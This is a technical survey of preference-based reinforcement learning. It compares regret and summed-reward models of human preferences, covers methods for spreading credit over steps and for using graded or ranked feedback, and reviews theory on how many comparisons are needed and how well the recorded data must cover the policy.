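The clip that approaches the exit has a regret of 0. In the other clip, each step away from the exit uses one move and adds another to the way back, so the total regret is 4. The model predicts that 98 per cent of answers favour the first clip.

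The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In one of the paper's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has less regret.

In theory, people's judgements of regret are more informative. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based answers determine the set of optimal policies, even if people never make mistakes. A constant added to the reward also affects the answers if it changes which actions are best, because it then changes the regret. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful in tasks they don't know well. It is also harder to fit, because $V^*$ changes whenever the reward does.

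An experiment tested which model describes people better. Volunteers learned a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. After people who misunderstood the game were excluded, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answer a person chose. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers reliably. Both models produced near-optimal policies from large sets of answers, and regret did so more often from small ones. The experiment used one small game, and the players had learned its reward function beforehand.

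### Fitting the wrong model

If people judge regret, it may seem surprising that methods based on summed reward work at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. The usual program looks for a number for each step such that the sums over segments predict the answers. If the answers depend on regret, the number that fits is minus the regret of the step, known as the optimal advantage:

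$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The last expression holds when the next state is certain. It is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential $\Phi$ is the optimal value function. The potential in the maze example produced the same 98 per cent as regret because it was minus the number of steps to the exit, which is the optimal value in that maze.

A program that makes this mistake therefore learns a reward with the right optimal policies. This reward is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. In 100 gridworlds, Q-learning learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward. An agent could also skip reinforcement learning and always take the highest-scoring action. Offline, it would then rely on the network's scores for actions the dataset doesn't contain, so the offline algorithm's conservatism is still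 useful.

The danger again comes from errors that act like a constant added to every score. In the maze, a step towards the exit has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so walking back and forth loses 2 per round trip. If the fitted scores are too high by more than 1 per step, the round trip gains reward and the robot never leaves. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 gridworlds. In 75 of the runs, using the scores as rewards performed differently from taking the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those 75, they could correctly predict which approach would do better from whether the loop with the highest total reward gained or lost reward. Padding the ends of episodes brought the best action's score closer to 0 but did not remove the bias. A program generated all the answers from the regret model, so the experiments show what happens if people judge regret but don't test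 whether they do.

### Asking people to judge differently

Researchers can try to get people to answer as the preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to match people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game.

In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, participants saw each segment's summed reward or its regret. Both displays moved their answers towards the intended model, but they require the true reward, which nobody has in practice. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with ten people per group. When people then judged a different game, training on summed reward still affected their answers but training on regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. Even so, untrained people's answers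 fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted summed reward.

The easiest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards summed reward by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them towards regret, but with nine people per group, the change could be due to chance.

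Answers that fitted the preference model more closely mostly led to better learned rewards. The exception was the group trained on summed reward and tested in the same game, whose answers fitted the model more closely but produced worse policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model's identifiability problems, since people who follow that model closely stop providing information about where a segment leads. Matching the question to the model seems worthwhile because wording is easy to change, but regret looks like the better target where people understand the task.

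### Spreading credit over the steps

Even if people do judge total reward, their answers don't show which steps earned it. When a person prefers segment A, the gradient of the loss with respect to each predicted step reward in A is the same, $-(1 - P(A \succ B))$. Training therefore pushes the predicted rewards for a decisive grasp and an idle pause upwards equally, and only other comparisons can separate them. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the learned rewards in a box-closing task were almost flat within a segment, unlike the true ones. They attribute this to the loss no longer separating two segments once the preferred one scores higher. Strictly, the push only weakens as the gap grows, but a small difference on every step is enough to predict most answers.

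Preference Transformer (Kim et al., 2023) changes both how each step's reward is computed and how the rewards are summed. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, computes each step's reward from the steps that led up to it. Another layer compares all the steps in the segment and gives each an importance weight. The Bradley–Terry model then uses the weighted sum of the rewards, so a few important steps can determine the prediction.

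In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) reran the methods and found a much smaller advantage than the original results showed. The scores below are for D4RL locomotion tasks with answers from real people.

| Dataset | Plain sum, original | Plain sum, rerun | Preference Transformer, original | Preference Transformer, rerun | Hindsight method | True reward |
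|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.6 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 77.4 | 83.0 | 97.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 57.8 | 86.3 | 69.0 | 78.7 | 104.0 | 107.4 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 72.1 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 82.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.3 | 90.8 | 110.1 | 102.2 | 108.9 | 111.7 |

Averaged over the four datasets, Preference Transformer's lead over the plain sum falls from 21 points to 3. Gao and colleagues note that choices such as reward normalisation can have a large effect. Normalisation sets the reward's scale and sometimes the constant added to it, so some gains that appear to come from better credit assignment may come from normalisation instead.

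Hindsight preference learning addresses the effect of luck on the learned rewards. Suppose a gamble leads to a good state 10 per cent of the time and a bad one otherwise, while a safe action leads to a neutral state. If the labelled segments happen to include many successful gambles, a plain reward model credits the decision to gamble as well as the good state that followed. In a test with four such comparisons, the plain model overrated the gamble in almost half of 500 runs, even though it predicted every preference correctly.

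The hindsight method first trains a network on the unlabelled data to compress the next few steps into a short code. It then fits a reward that depends on the state, the action and this code, so a gamble can get a high reward when a win follows and a low one when a loss follows. To label each state and action in the dataset, it samples many codes that could plausibly follow and averages the resulting rewards. Most gambles in the unlabelled data lose, so gambling gets a low average reward. The method corrects for luck because it assumes that people judge outcomes, whereas the regret model assumes that people already correct for luck themselves.

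The clearest gain came on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. Using recordings of human demonstrations, the method scored 70.9, against 14.1 for the plain sum and 11.2 for Preference Transformer. On a hammering task every method scored close to zero, but so did training on the true reward. The method may give too little credit to a good action if clumsy controllers usually followed it with poor ones, because the average depends on what happened next in the recordings.

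Search-based preference weighting, the method of Gao and colleagues in the 2025 paper, takes its weights from an expert demonstration. For each step in a segment, it finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The weights are

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly they concentrate on the closest matches. With $\tau = 1$, three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then fits the reward using the weighted sum. Steps unlike anything in the demonstration have little influence on the fit, so their rewards depend more on how the network generalises.

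Across eight Meta-World robot tasks with 100 scripted labels each, this method's average success rate was 62 per cent, against 45 for the plain sum and 34 for Preference Transformer. In the box-closing task it was 47 per cent, while both of the others stayed below 2. However, of the three, only this method had an expert demonstration. Preference Transformer's low success rates here suggest that a more flexible reward network can be a disadvantage when labels are scarce.

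*DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) judges each step separately instead of summing over the segment. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover data from noise. The model predicts the added noise accurately for data like those it has learned to reproduce, and *DPR* converts this accuracy into a score $D$ between 0 and 1. Training raises $D$ for every step of a preferred segment and lowers it for every step of a rejected one. The reward is $-\ln(1-D)$, averaged over different noise levels.

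This treats every step of a rejected segment as bad, even if the segment lost narrowly to an excellent one. A second version therefore adds a "preferred" or "rejected" label to the network's input and compares how well the network predicts the noise for the same step under each label. Pang and colleagues report that rewards from diffusion models outperformed those from ordinary networks and transformers on locomotion and robot-hand tasks. But the formula always gives a positive reward, so unless the program recentres it, the agent earns more with every extra step. That helps a robot that has to stay upright, but in a maze it could favour a 20-step route over a 5-step one.

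## Recording how strongly one segment is preferred

The strength of a preference matters because reinforcement learning adds rewards together. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that saves a few seconds but brushes against a chair. Some comparisons show that people prefer faster segments, and others that they prefer segments without contact. Deciding whether the shortcut is worthwhile also requires knowing which preference is stronger. Plain answers contain only indirect evidence of this, such as how often people contradict each other.

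Cao and colleagues proposed an early way to ask how strong a preference is in 2020, using labels between 0 and 1. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used a slider in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. Li and colleagues applied the idea to offline learning with a method called Scaling Preference. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *SPLC* that this method lets people express how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another, which makes the reward learned from offline data more accurate. "Scaling" in the title of Li and colleagues' article therefore refers to graded answers.

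### Choices, ties, grades and ratings

A plain choice has two answers. A tie option adds a third, which gives some information about strength because people use it when the difference is too small to matter. A graded preference has several levels on each side, such as "slightly better" and "much better", or a continuous scale. Wilde and colleagues describe all of these except the plain choice as settings of one slider that runs from −1 (a strong preference for the second option) to 1 (a strong preference for the first), with 0 meaning no preference. A step size of 1 gives the slider three positions, which amounts to a choice with a tie option, and a step size of 0.1 gives it 21.

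For an absolute rating, a person judges one segment at a time, for example as "good" or "very good". Subtracting one rating from another gives a graded preference for that pair, so 20 ratings give 190 preferences. But the person has to apply the same standard to every segment. Two segments both rated "good" also count as tied, even if the person would easily choose between them side by side. Choi and colleagues note that finer answers of either kind are harder to collect than a choice with a tie option.

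### What a soft label does

The simplest way to use a graded answer is to store it as a soft label $y$, a number between 0 and 1, and put it into the usual cross-entropy loss in place of a plain 0 or 1. Let $g$ be the gap between the predicted returns of segments A and B, and $p$ the predicted chance that a person prefers A. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial g} = p - y, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

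Training widens the gap while $p$ is below $y$ and narrows it when $p$ is above. The loss is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

$$g = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$$

A label of 0.9 therefore has a target gap of 2.20, a label of 0.7 has a target of 0.85, and a tie has a target of 0. A hard label of 1 has no finite target, because $p$ never reaches 1. Training keeps widening the gap, more and more slowly, until other comparisons, a limit on the network's output or the end of training stops it. The gap keeps widening whether the person saw a trivial difference or an enormous one.

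Soft labels also have to be consistent with each other, because reward gaps add up. If A beats B with a label of 0.9 and B beats C with 0.9, the gap between A and C should be 4.39, which corresponds to a label of 0.988. But a person who uses 0.9 to mean "much better" may give 0.9 to all three pairs. No reward fits all three labels exactly, and the best fit has gaps of 1.63, 1.63 and 3.27. A scale with a fixed top level therefore tends to compress large differences.

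A small change to a label moves the target gap much more near the end of the scale than near the middle. Raising a label from 0.50 to 0.54 adds 0.16 to the gap, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65. But the loss is flatter near the end, so other comparisons can override an extreme label more easily than a moderate one.

### Margins and weights

Instead of changing the label, a program can subtract a margin $m$ from the gap inside the logistic function, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. The loss for a preferred segment A is then

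$$\text{loss} = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-m)}}$$

With a margin of 2, a gap of 2 produces the same loss as a gap of 0 without a margin. The program can also leave the logistic function unchanged and multiply the loss by a weight $w$. Some researchers call the result the scaled Bradley–Terry loss.

The table compares these uses at two gaps. A positive number means training widens the gap, and a negative one means training narrows it.

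| Use of the answer | Target gap | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | None | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Soft label of 0.7 | 0.85 | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Soft label of 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Margin of 2 | None | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Weight of 3 | None | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Unlike margins and weights, a soft label can narrow the reward gap between two correctly ordered segments when it has grown too large. This makes it the most direct way to express "slightly better", but also the most vulnerable to a grade that is too low.

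A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the comparison three times. If nobody contradicts the answer, this mainly speeds up training. The weight matters more when people disagree. Suppose eight people strongly prefer A and two slightly prefer B. With equal weights, the best-fitting gap between the rewards of A and B is 1.39, which predicts that 80 per cent choose A. With weights of 3 and 1, the gap is 2.48 and the prediction is 92 per cent. The model then no longer predicts how often people choose A, though this may be a sensible way to count a mild minority preference.

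### A formula for grades

In Cao and colleagues' system, the reward network trains on the graded answers as soft labels. They also provide a formula that can stand in for a person. A program collects the true returns of the segments and finds the 10th and 90th percentiles, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. If segment A has the higher return, its label is

$$y = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{R_A - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

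with the fraction limited to between 0 and 1. Segment B's return helps decide which segment wins but has no effect on the strength. Suppose the percentiles are 0 and 10. A return of 9 beats a return of 8 with a label of 0.95, while a return of 4 beats a return of 0 with a label of only 0.70. The true differences are 1 and 4, but the target gaps are 2.94 and 0.85. The formula measures how good the better segment is, which is closer to an absolute rating than to a graded preference.

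The experiments trained five simulated robots online, with 700 or 1,400 labels. With 1,400 labels, graded answers raised the return over plain ones by about 1,000 points on the walker and from about 300 to 350 on the swimmer. They also did better on the cheetah and ant, but made no difference on the hopper. The article describes labels from both people and the formula but doesn't make clear which produced these results. If it was the formula, the labels contained information about the true reward that plain comparisons lack, so the improvement isn't evidence that people's grades are useful.

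Numerical labels also let a program predict some answers with ordinary regression. When it predicted 420 of the 1,400 answers (30 per cent), performance held up on four of the five robots. When it predicted half, performance fell to roughly that of an agent trained without human answers. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a person would have taken 21 to 35 minutes to give those 420 answers.

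### Sliders and personal scales

Wilde and colleagues start from the difference between the two options. In their model, a person moves the slider in proportion to the gap in reward, until the gap reaches a threshold $\beta$ and the slider is at its end:

$$\psi = \frac{R_P - R_Q}{\beta}, \quad \text{limited to } -1 \le \psi \le 1$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are two paths a robot could take. The threshold is $\beta = \alpha\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two possible paths and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. Suppose $\delta = 10$ and the rewards of $P$ and $Q$ differ by 3.5. Someone with $\alpha = 1$ moves the slider to 0.35, while someone with $\alpha = 0.35$ moves it all the way to 1. Because $\beta$ isn't known in advance, the robot estimates it along with the reward.

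The reward is a weighted sum of a few features chosen by an expert. Suppose path P scores 2 higher than Q on speed and 1 lower on distance from a hot stove. If the person simply chooses P, the robot learns that $2w_1 - w_2 \ge 0$, which rules out half of the possible weights. If the person moves the slider to 0.5, the robot learns that $2w_1 - w_2 = 0.5\beta$. With perfect answers, two different equations of this kind determine both weights and $\beta$, apart from an overall scale that doesn't affect which path is best. Plain choices only narrow the range of possible weights. An answer at the end of the slider also gives an inequality, though a tighter one than a plain choice does.

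People aren't that precise, so the full model adds normally distributed noise to the slider position and rounds the result to the nearest step. Each answer then favours a range of weights instead of determining them exactly. In a driving simulation, the slider led to better learning than plain choices, and two user studies suggested the same.

Offline learning has fewer of these advantages. Wilde and colleagues' robot chooses each pair of paths to be as informative as possible, while an offline program can only choose from recorded segments. A neural network that scores every step also has thousands of parameters, too many for a handful of equations to determine.

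The slider model and the soft label convert the same answer to a reward gap differently. In Wilde and colleagues' model, moving the slider from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the reward gap. Converting these positions to soft labels of 0.7 and 0.9 multiplies the target gap by 2.6. The better conversion depends on how people use the slider.

### Soft labels from rules

Chen and colleagues use soft labels in offline learning, but a program generates them from rules, without human raters. Their robot has to cross a crowd without hitting anyone. The program compares two recorded 15-step segments and first checks for collisions. If only one segment contains a collision, the other is preferred with a label of 0.9. Otherwise, the segment in which the robot makes more progress towards the goal is preferred with a label of about 0.7, and equal progress gives about 0.5. The program shifts these last two labels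 by up to 0.1 according to how often the robot came dangerously close to a pedestrian in each segment.

The target gap is thus 2.20 for avoiding a collision and between 0.41 and 1.39 for greater progress. The labels show which rule decided the comparison, but mostly not how large the difference was. Being a centimetre closer to the goal gets the same label as being a metre closer. The rules always rank safety above progress, but the soft labels do not preserve this priority under a plain sum of rewards, where three segments that each win on progress by 0.85 would outweigh one collision. With a hard label, training would keep widening the collision gap.

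The program labelled 2,000 pairs from a dataset of 500,000 steps, and a version of Preference Transformer learned the reward. Chen and colleagues then trained policies with three offline algorithms, including TD3BC, which adds imitation of the recorded actions to an ordinary algorithm. Each policy was tested on 500 cases with six simulated pedestrians. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the robot reached its goal.

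| Offline algorithm | Hand-written reward | Reward from human labels | Method for corrupted labels | Rule-made soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 93.4 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 36.4 | 82.6 | 86.2 | 95.4 |
| TD3BC | 82.4 | 62.2 | 79.0 | 90.6 |

With implicit Q-learning, the lead over the hand-written reward is six test cases out of 500, which could easily be chance. The leads with the other algorithms are much larger. However, Chen and colleagues did not train on hard labels from the same rules, so the gains may come from the rules rather than the grading. Writing the rules also brings back some of the reward design that human comparisons were meant to avoid.

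### Strength from ranked lists

Choi and colleagues get information about the strength of preferences from ordinary comparisons that allow ties. Their method, Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE), sorts segments into a ranked list, where segments that the person judges equal share a group. To place a new segment, the person compares it with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. Placing a segment among seven groups takes at most three answers.

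The program then creates a comparison for every pair in the list. If A ranks below B and B below C, the training data contain all three pairs. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it has to be the largest. With independent pairs, most segments appear only once, so the program can't relate gaps this way.

A ranking still doesn't measure strength directly. If segments A, B and C have returns of 0, 1 and 10, they rank in the same order as they would with returns of 0, 9 and 10, although B is close to A in the first case and close to C in the second. Rank becomes more informative as the list grows, because the number of segments between two others shows how far apart they are within the dataset. But that gap in rank doesn't match the difference in reward if most of the recorded segments are equally mediocre.

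In the experiments, 100 answers placed about 47 segments and produced more than 1,100 pairs. Independent sampling would have used 200 segments and produced 100 pairs. The additional pairs follow from the answers, assuming that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. These pairs contain no extra human judgement, and one mistake early in a search can put a segment on the wrong side of many others.

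LiRE also changes how returns predict preferences. The Bradley–Terry model normally uses the exponential of each return, but LiRE keeps returns positive and uses them directly:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{R_A}{R_A + R_B}$$

A predicted chance of 0.9 now requires A's return to be nine times B's instead of 2.20 higher. This spreads out the rewards of good segments. Choi and colleagues tested the list and the linear formula separately on four Meta-World robot tasks, using 500 scripted answers and implicit Q-learning. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

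| Method | Button press | Box closing | Dial turning | Lever pulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, exponential | 9.6 | 10.3 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Ranked lists, exponential | 12.9 | 22.7 | 65.9 | 57.9 |
| Independent pairs, linear | 36.9 | 11.3 | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| Ranked lists, linear | 67.2 | 51.5 | 79.1 | 95.7 |

On average across the tasks, the lists alone add 10 points, the linear formula alone adds 19, and both together add 43. Much of LiRE's lead over earlier methods therefore depends on the formula, which any of those methods could adopt. Among methods that use the linear formula, the lists still add 24 points. In the box-closing task, the lists also raise the correlation between learned and true segment returns from 0.74 to 0.96.

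Longer lists generally did better, even though they covered fewer segments. With 500 answers in total, success at lever pulling rose from 70 per cent with independent pairs to 99 per cent with a single list. LiRE also depends on fine distinctions. Its advantage shrank when the script called more pairs tied, and eventually disappeared on the button task.

Mistakes did less damage than one might expect from the long chains of derived pairs. Even when the script answered wrongly 30 per cent of the time, LiRE did better at lever pulling than independent pairs with no mistakes, using the linear formula for both. A segment usually appears in many derived pairs, so correct answers about its neighbours can partly compensate for a wrong one.

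In a test with human feedback, one author made 200 comparisons for each method on a new version of the button task. With the linear formula, success was 91 per cent for LiRE and 43 per cent for independent pairs. With the exponential formula, the figures were 78 and 38 per cent. These differences are large, but they come from one task and a judge who knew the method well. Ranking also takes longer than independent pairs when many people are available to answer, because each question depends on the previous answer.

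*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) also works without graded answers. It gives each pair its own scaling parameter in the loss. Pairs with ambiguous preferences get small parameters, which leads to more similar rewards for the two segments. This can happen when the gap between the rewards is divided by a small number before the logistic function is applied. A gap of 0.5 normally predicts a preference of 62 per cent, but dividing it by 0.125 raises the prediction to 98 per cent, so training does little to widen the gap further. However, the parameters don't add any human judgement. If someone answers two unrelated pairs once each, those answers can't show that one preference was much stronger than the other.

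### How much a graded answer can convey

A plain choice between two segments conveys at most 1 bit. Adding a tie option raises the maximum to 1.6 bits, five levels raise it to 2.3, and a slider with 21 positions raises it to 4.4. Answers reach these maximums only if every level is equally likely, given what the program already knows, and the person never makes a mistake.

Real answers are unlikely to be spread evenly across the levels or free of errors. If half of all answers fall on the middle level, 20 per cent on each level beside it and 5 per cent at each end, the most an answer on a five-level scale can convey drops to 1.9 bits. Errors also reduce the information. Suppose the levels are equally likely, but the person hits the intended level only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise lands on a neighbouring one. The answer then conveys about 1.1 bits, barely more than a plain choice without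 errors. Plain choices contain errors too, especially on close pairs, so which format conveys more depends on how errors in each increase as the question becomes harder.

Counting bits also ignores what kind of information the answers carry. In Knox and colleagues' gamble, a person who never errs gives the same plain answers whether the prize is 11 or 9. On a slider with $\beta = 20$, the person would place a win over the safe result at 0.55 if the prize is 11 and at 0.45 if it is 9, and would place the safe result over a loss of 10 at 0.50. If the person can place the slider to the nearest 0.05, these two answers show whether the gamble or the safe result is the better choice. A five-level scale with steps of 0.5 would put all of these answers on the same level, so it could not distinguish the prizes either.

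### Whether people use the scale consistently

A person may use a grade to show how much better one clip is or how confident they are in their choice. If a robot takes the same route in two clips but finishes one step sooner in one of them, the person is certain which is better even though the difference is small. If poor lighting hides whether a robot crashed, the difference may be huge, but the person can only guess which clip is better.

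The Bradley–Terry model doesn't separate the size of the difference between two segments from a person's confidence in choosing one, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. Storing "slightly better" as 0.6 implies that four people in ten would choose the slower clip, when probably none would. Instructions should specify whether people are rating size or confidence. A size rating can set a margin or a calibrated gap, while a confidence rating can set a weight, because a confident answer is usually better evidence, or a soft label if the person can estimate the chance of being wrong.

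People also differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose one person rarely goes beyond 0.65 and another readily gives 0.95 for the same difference. The target gaps are then 0.62 and 2.94. If both judge the same pairs, the fitted gap falls between these values. But if the cautious person judges all the segments from a corridor and the other judges all those from a junction, the fitted reward penalizes mistakes at the junction almost five times as heavily as equally bad ones in the corridor. The policy can then make the wrong trade-off between the two places, even if every comparison has the right winner. More answers from the same people would not remove this error, whereas random slips of the slider tend to average out.

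The most direct remedy is to estimate each person's threshold, as Wilde and colleagues do. This requires enough answers from each person and assumes the threshold stays constant during the session. Plain choices need some calibration too. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared preference models, they tried a range of reward scales and used the one that best fitted each set of answers. Having people judge some of the same pairs would help a program detect differences between their scales, but they would cover fewer new segments.

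Another remedy is to keep only the order of the scores and discard the size of the difference between them. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts scores into preferences for agents that learn while a person scores their behaviour in real time, because such scores are often noisy and inconsistent. If a person becomes stricter over an hour, comparing two scores from the same minute removes most of the change. Response times would need similar care as a sign of preference strength, since a slow answer may mean a close decision or a distracted person.

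Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people for plain choices between segments. Training might also help with graded answers, though they did not test that. Practice on a few pairs with agreed grades could give people a shared idea of what "much better" means. This would be harder in a new task, where the people writing the instructions may not yet know how large the differences between segments are.

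## What theory says about the number and spread of comparisons

The argument that more feedback leads to a better policy relies on three claims:

1. More comparisons reduce the learned reward's error on the recorded data.
2. If the error is small on the data, it is also small where the new policy goes.
3. If the reward error is small, the new policy is close to the best one.

Theory supports the claim about recorded data under fairly mild assumptions. The other two can fail even with unlimited comparisons.

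### How error on the data falls

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from a wall. People's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights $\theta^*$, and the program fits weights $\hat\theta$ to them. If $x_i$ is the difference in features between the two options in comparison $i$, the true reward gap is $\theta^* \cdot x_i$ and the predicted gap is $\hat\theta \cdot x_i$. When the compared pairs vary in every feature direction, the bound is

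$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot x_i\big]^2} \;\le\; c\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted gaps over the pairs people compared. On the right, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The constant $c$ is the same for every problem, but the theorem doesn't give its value. The factor $\kappa$ depends on how large the rewards can be.

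Because $n$ is under the square root, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons, for example 2,000 instead of 500. A tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many. Making the bound more certain to hold takes far fewer extra comparisons than making it tighter. With ten features, lowering the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent takes 18 per cent more comparisons, while doubling the number of features takes 77 per cent more.

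Zhu and colleagues also consider rankings of several options. A program can split each ranking into pairs and fit them as ordinary comparisons, and the error still shrinks. With enough data, though, fitting each ranking as a whole is more accurate, because its pairs aren't independent.

### Why a wide range of returns is expensive

The factor $\kappa$ is one over the slope of the logistic function at a gap of $R$:

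$$\kappa = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$$

In the linear case, $R$ is the maximum allowed length of the feature vector times the maximum allowed length of the weight vector. For whole trajectories, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses the range of possible returns. The required number of comparisons grows with $\kappa^2$.

| Range of returns | Wrong answers at the largest gap | $\kappa^2$ |
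|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 in 100 | 91 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 485 million |

This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the reward gap grows. A gap of 0 predicts that 50 per cent of people prefer the better segment, and a gap of 1 predicts 73 per cent, so about 20 answers can usually tell the two gaps apart. Gaps of 5 and 6 predict 99.3 and 99.8 per cent, and telling them apart takes about 1,000 answers. For a single pair, the number of answers needed grows with $\kappa$ instead of $\kappa^2$, so the bound overstates it, but the growth is exponential either way.

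Comparing segments of similar quality can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose two segments differ in quality by 10, and the dataset contains nine others spaced evenly between them. Estimating the ten small gaps and adding them up takes about one-fortieth as many answers as comparing the two ends directly, for the same accuracy. Graded answers might also help, because a slider moves as far when the gap grows from 5 to 6 as when it grows from 0 to 1, provided it hasn't reached its end. However, these theorems cover only plain choices between segments.

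*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor for language models that can keep producing new answers. The method works in rounds, each comparing the new policy with an opponent, the policy from the round before. Against a weak opponent, a policy wins almost every comparison even if it is far from the best, so the results contain little information about how to improve it. But each new policy still gets at least a fixed amount more reward than its opponent, so after about $R$ rounds the opponent is good enough for the comparisons to be informative.

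The number of comparisons then grows as $R^7$ instead of exponentially. Ignoring constants, $R^7$ is larger than $e^{2R}$ at $R = 5$ (78,000 against 22,000), but almost 50 times smaller at $R = 10$. The proof also assumes that the preference probabilities are linear in known features. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives another polynomial bound, but with slower improvement over time, and conjectures that the slower rate is unavoidable.

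This method doesn't work with a fixed dataset, because each round needs people to judge behaviour from the latest policy. People can still answer in rounds offline, and the program can use earlier answers to pick close pairs. But segments can't be compared with anything better than the best one recorded. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, regard the exponential factor as a fundamental property of the Bradley–Terry model, and their offline bound still contains it.

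### What the recordings have to cover

Suppose a robot can turn left or right at a junction, each turn has a reward between 0 and 1, and every recorded run turns left. However many of these runs people compare, their answers contain no information about right turns. A learned reward of 0 for turning right fits the answers as well as a reward of 1.

Formal definitions of coverage measure how far a dataset is from this situation. For a target policy $\pi$, per-step coverage is

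$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

Here $d^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the target policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the same probability in the recorded data. A value of 1 means the data match the policy, and larger values mean worse coverage. For a policy that always turns right, the ratio is infinite if no recorded run turns right and 100 if one in a hundred does.

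In the second case, 1,000 random pairs include only about 20 that compare a right turn with a left turn. If the rewards are similar, the standard error of the estimated gap between them is about 0.45. With equal numbers of left and right turns, about 500 pairs would compare the two, and the standard error would be 0.09. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from pairs sampled in advance depends to some extent on coverage.

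### Why comparisons of whole trajectories need more

Now suppose a maze has ten junctions in a row, where both turns lead to the next junction. The recorded robot picks left or right at random each time, and the target policy always turns right. Every right turn appears in half of the runs, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2. The complete run of ten right turns appears only once in 1,024 runs. Zhan and colleagues measure this with per-trajectory coverage:

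$$C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a whole trajectory. They show that $C_{\text{traj}}$ can be as large as $C_{\text{step}}^H$ for runs of $H$ steps.

If the reward can depend on the whole run in any way, the larger number matters, because no other run shows how good ten right turns are. Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is not enough even when rewards add up over steps. For any value of $C_{\text{step}}$ above 1, there are problems in which every method falls short of the best policy by an amount that more comparisons can't reduce.

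A maze with two junctions shows how this can happen. Half of the recorded runs turn left and then right, and the other half turn right and then left. Each turn appears in half of the runs, so per-step coverage is good. If people find the two kinds of run equally good, turning right instead of left is worth the same amount at both junctions, but that amount could be 0.5 or −0.5. Two right turns are the best route in the first case and the worst in the second, and even unlimited comparisons between the recorded runs can't distinguish the two cases. Recorded rewards for each step would distinguish them, and so would comparisons between single steps.

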